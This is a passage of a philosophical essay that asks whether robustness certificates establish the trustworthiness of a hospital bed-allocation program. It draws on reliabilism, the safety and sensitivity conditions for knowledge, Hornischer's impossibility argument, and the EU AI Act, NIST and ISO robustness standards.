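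In the 12 cases with a problematic neighbour, the certificate is worse than no information, because it proves that the program gives the neighbouring file the same decision as the reviewed one, which the doctors said would be wrong for the neighbour. In the 15 cases where the program chose the wrong patient, it also chooses the wrong patient everywhere else in the set where the right answer is the same. So in 27 of the 165 certified cases, about one in six, the audit found a stable mistake.

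The hospital can recover part of the 12 cases by claiming less. A certificate for a large perturbation set also covers every smaller set inside it. If the problem arises only when A's potassium rises by more than 0.3 millimoles per litre, the hospital can limit its claim to rises of up to 0.3, and the argument holds again.

If the hospital drew the 200 cases at random, it can estimate how often a review would extend to the neighbouring files for similar patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 75 per cent. This is not an estimate of the program's accuracy, because some of the 35 uncertified decisions may also be correct.

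### Finding where the right answer changes

Doctors can't read every file in a large perturbation set, but sometimes they only need to judge one. Suppose the set allows small changes to 20 measurements, and the doctors agree whether raising each one strengthens or weakens A's claim to the bed. They can then build the file least favourable to A. If A should still get the bed on that file, A should get it on every file in the set. The doctors therefore don't have to check more than a million combinations of highest and lowest values.

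The shortcut fails if the doctors have the direction wrong. Potassium is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so the value that gives A the weakest claim may lie in the middle of the range. A higher value can also strengthen one patient's claim and weaken another's, as Dancy's examples of reasons suggest.

Another method is to ask the doctors for the smallest change that would make them choose differently. If the program's decision is certified for changes of up to 0.10 on the hospital's scale, but a change of 0.06 would make the doctors prefer B, the argument holds only for changes below 0.06. The doctors should answer before they see the program's decision, so that it doesn't influence them. They also need to consider changes that look tiny in the file, such as a missing "not" in a note about consent.

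The hospital could instead draw neighbouring files at random and have the doctors decide each one. If none of 60 files needs a different decision, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 5 per cent of the set does. But the argument requires that there be no exceptions, and the hospital can claim only that the program is right for most of the set.

All these methods depend on reviewers whose judgments vary. If the hospital's doctors resemble the people in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, they will waver most in close cases, where it matters most whether the right answer changes. The hospital could count a case as covered only if several doctors independently agree about the whole set. This would lower the 69 per cent figure but make it more credible.

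The reason-based agent that Dargasz designed instead applies each reason it learns from the moral judge to every situation with the same morally relevant facts. If the judge says that the robot should have rescued a man because he was drowning, the correction also covers a woman drowning on the other side of the bridge. Other people can see why the two cases should get the same answer, and can challenge that reasoning. But if the judge left out a fact that matters, the agent would repeat the mistake in every similar case.

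### Patients unlike any reviewed case

The argument doesn't apply to a patient whose file lies outside every reviewed perturbation set, and there may be many such patients. Suppose each of a new patient's 20 measurements has a 90 per cent chance of being close enough to the corresponding measurement in the nearest reviewed file. If these chances are independent, all 20 will be close enough for about 12 per cent of new patients. The hospital can estimate the real figure by checking how many of its next thousand patients fall inside a reviewed set.

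For the others, the hospital has to rely on ordinary statistics. Suppose 24 of the 35 uncertified decisions in the audit were correct. The program was right in 174 of 200 cases, or 87 per cent, and if the cases were a random sample, its accuracy on similar patients is probably between 82 and 92 per cent. This estimate doesn't require a certificate, and it applies even to patients far from any reviewed file. But it is an average, so it can't show that the decision about a particular patient is right.

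The estimate also holds only while new patients resemble the old ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, observe that models with impressive accuracy in training can fail in "spectacular or unexpected ways" once people use them. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the American market, although critics found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. The mismatch shows that success in one country didn't establish Watson's reliability elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors could have been.

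### Competence and willingness

A person can be right about a case without being trustworthy, so accounts of trustworthiness require more than correct decisions. Dargasz, for example, requires consistent willingness as well as reliable competence. A certificate helps establish competence by showing that trivial details don't change the program's decisions. Competence also requires that those decisions be good, which the doctors' review has to establish.

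A certificate for the hospital's ranking provides almost no evidence of willingness to follow it. It doesn't show that the software that assigns beds follows the ranking, or that the hospital's managers let it. The hospital could provide slightly more evidence by proving that no entry about a patient's donations can change the software's choice. That would rule out one improper influence on the software, but a manager could still phone the ward and ask staff to give a donor a bed.

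Dargasz also wants people to be able to inspect the agent's reasons, so that they base their trust on accurate expectations of what it can and can't do. A certificate can help set those expectations if the hospital publishes the perturbation set along with it. Doctors would know exactly what to expect if they read that the choice doesn't change when the recorded temperature is wrong by up to 0.2 °C, but not if they read only that the program is robust.

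### When people may rely on a computation

Computational reliabilism is a philosophical account of when people are justified in believing a computer's output. It builds on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to Durán, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. The person doesn't have to understand how the algorithm works, just as a biologist can trust a microscope without being able to build one.

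Robustness is only one of four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek (2018) list for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. The others are verification and validation, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán's later version of this account groups the evidence for reliability into three types, and a stability certificate provides only the first, evidence of technical performance. The other two are links to established scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by scientists and the public.

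Durán illustrates why this isn't enough with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network's AUROC was 0.954, meaning it usually rated a criminal's photo as more suspicious than a non-criminal's. (Durán says the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, which is a different measure.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found real differences between the two sets of photos. The score stayed high when they changed the network's design and retrained it.

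The result was accurate on their photos and stable across designs, but Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the accepted science of crime connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. Similarly, a hospital program could match past decisions about beds very closely, even after retraining, without being right about who should get a bed.

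*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as relative to a task. If the hospital's program is reliable at estimating medical benefit, its users are justified in accepting the figure of 0.62. They would need a separate justification for accepting that A should get the bed, because that also depends on whether benefit is the right basis for the choice.

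Stability does add evidence that a good track record lacks. Durán understands reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. A track record contains only past cases, while a certificate covers neighbouring cases that no one has seen. Where the doctors have confirmed that the right answer stays the same across those cases, the certificate is direct evidence of reliability in Durán's sense.

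### Safety and sensitivity

Two further conditions from epistemology fit decisions well. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson connect knowledge with safety, which requires that a belief couldn't easily have been false. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), required sensitivity, meaning that the person wouldn't have held the belief if it had been false. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right has a true belief that is neither safe nor sensitive. A minute earlier, the belief would have been false, and the person would have held it anyway.

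In the hospital's case, a decision is safe if the program is right about the actual file and all files close to it. The argument from reviewed cases proves safety, and the audit found 138 decisions safe within their perturbation sets. In the 12 cases with a problematic neighbour, the decision is right but not safe.

A safe decision doesn't have to be stable. A program that is right about every possible file would switch from A to B at p = 0.6333, where the right answer changes. Its decision at p = 0.6334 would be unstable, but it would also be right about every neighbouring file. Stability matters because records contain errors. If the recorded value of p may be wrong by 0.01, even this program could choose the wrong patient when the true value is 0.6334.

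A decision is sensitive if the program would have chosen differently had a different choice been right. To test this, the hospital has to find the smallest realistic change that makes B the right choice and see whether the program switches to B. If that change lies inside the certified set, the certificate proves that the program doesn't switch, so the decision is insensitive. If the change lies outside the set, the certificate doesn't cover it, and the hospital needs paired tests that include changes to morally relevant facts.

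Doctors have reason to care about both conditions. A program that always names the first patient on the list makes a safe decision whenever that patient is clearly the right choice, but it would name the same patient if the facts were reversed. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a check for this kind of problem in a program that predicted acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers changed the weights of diagnostic markers and observed how the predictions changed, to make sure the program was using clinically meaningful information.

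### Conditions that cannot all hold

One might hope to build stability into the definition of trustworthiness by requiring that a program never make a decision that a small change could overturn. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this hope fails under quite general conditions. A program shows a behaviour robustly if it also shows it for all sufficiently similar inputs. The proof uses four principles, each of which looks reasonable:

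- If a program shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent for some input, there is an input for which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the program's immunity to being tricked into it.

In the hospital, the program is immune for a given file if it names A or if no small change to the file would make it name A. Suppose that naming A is trustworthy, but that for some file the program names B and a small change would make it name A. The program isn't immune for that file. By the principles, immunity is trustworthy too, so it must be robustly absent for some file, meaning that the program isn't immune for that file or for any of its close neighbours. The program therefore doesn't name A for any of them, yet a small change to the file would make it name A. The changed file is one of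 the close neighbours, so this is a contradiction.

So a small change in the input can never make the program start naming A. By the principle that trustworthy behaviour is robust, a small change can never make it stop naming A either. If patients' files vary without gaps, the program must name A for all of them or for none, as in the chain argument about similar cases. Hornischer notes that this does no harm when the two kinds of input form well-separated clusters. But in other tasks, many inputs have close neighbours of both kinds, so no useful program can be robust.

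Hornischer considers two weaker definitions of robustness. Under one, each decision only has to stay the same under changes up to some size, however tiny. This is too weak, because a badly trained neural network can meet it. If the network's score varies continuously with its input and the program outputs "stop sign" whenever the score is above 0.9, every "stop sign" output is robust in this sense, however bad the training was. Even a score of 0.9001 stays above 0.9 if the change to the input is small enough.

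The other definition requires the decision to stay the same for most nearby inputs, say 70 per cent, with closer inputs counting for more. Hornischer finds this more promising but points out that two properties can each be robust when their combination is not. For example, the hospital's program could name A for 80 per cent of the nearby files and mark the case as urgent for 80 per cent, but do both for only 60 per cent, which is below the threshold.

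### What exactly stays the same

Some of the confusion about stability and trust comes from using one word for different things. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay the same, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. If T is the target, Tₘ is the target after change m, and α is the tolerance, robustness requires

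d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every change m in the domain

where d measures how far apart two states of the target are. The user has to choose the domain, and Freiesleben and Grote say that a domain containing every possible change would generally make little sense, because some conditions always exist in which a model does badly. They also expect the tolerance to be much stricter for a program that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

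Saying what should stay stable, the target of robustness, matters most for trust. Suppose a program is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the hospital then replaces its scanner. The program corrects its 10 old mistakes but makes 10 new ones. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, so its performance is perfectly robust. But 20 patients received a different decision, so the program did badly if the target is the individual decision.

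Freiesleben and Grote note that a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but had become less common by the end of 2022 because the virus had mutated. A program that kept giving the same diagnosis for the same symptoms would have become less accurate even though its predictions were perfectly stable.

They add that robustness is relative to how well the model works at the start, so it makes sense to ask whether a model is robust only if it already does well on new data of the same kind as its training data. Otherwise, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Some findings of robustness count against a method. Saliency maps are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but researchers found that some hardly changed when the model itself did. An explanation of a model should change when the model changes, so this stability suggested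 that the maps weren't explaining it.

### Laws and technical standards

Official texts also treat stability as one property among several. An expert group set up by the European Commission said in 2019 that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, so a robust system would still need to be ethical.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article treats resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies as robustness and resilience to deliberately manipulated inputs as cybersecurity, although computer scientists usually call both robustness. A stability certificate could help the hospital's supplier meet the robustness or cybersecurity requirement,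 but not the accuracy requirement. Other articles cover human oversight and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for the hospital's program would depend on whether it counts as a triage system or as part of a medical device.

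The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation for other features of trustworthy AI, such as safety, transparency and fairness. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, or to values accepted as true, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. It says that the two can conflict. Under the framework, a robust system should also limit harm in settings its designers didn't foresee. For the hospital's program, this could mean passing an unfamiliar case to the doctors instead of producing the usual answer.

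ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the closest of these texts to the mathematics of certificates, since it explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes stability, which concerns whether the output stays the same over a chosen domain, from sensitivity, which concerns how much the output varies as the inputs change. Sensitivity in this sense measures the size of the variation and not whether the new output is right, so it differs from Nozick's sensitivity. The standard also treats the relevance of each input to the output as a further property. An engineer could use that part of the standard to find out how strongly a patient's age affects the ranking, but the hospital would still have to decide whether age should affect it.
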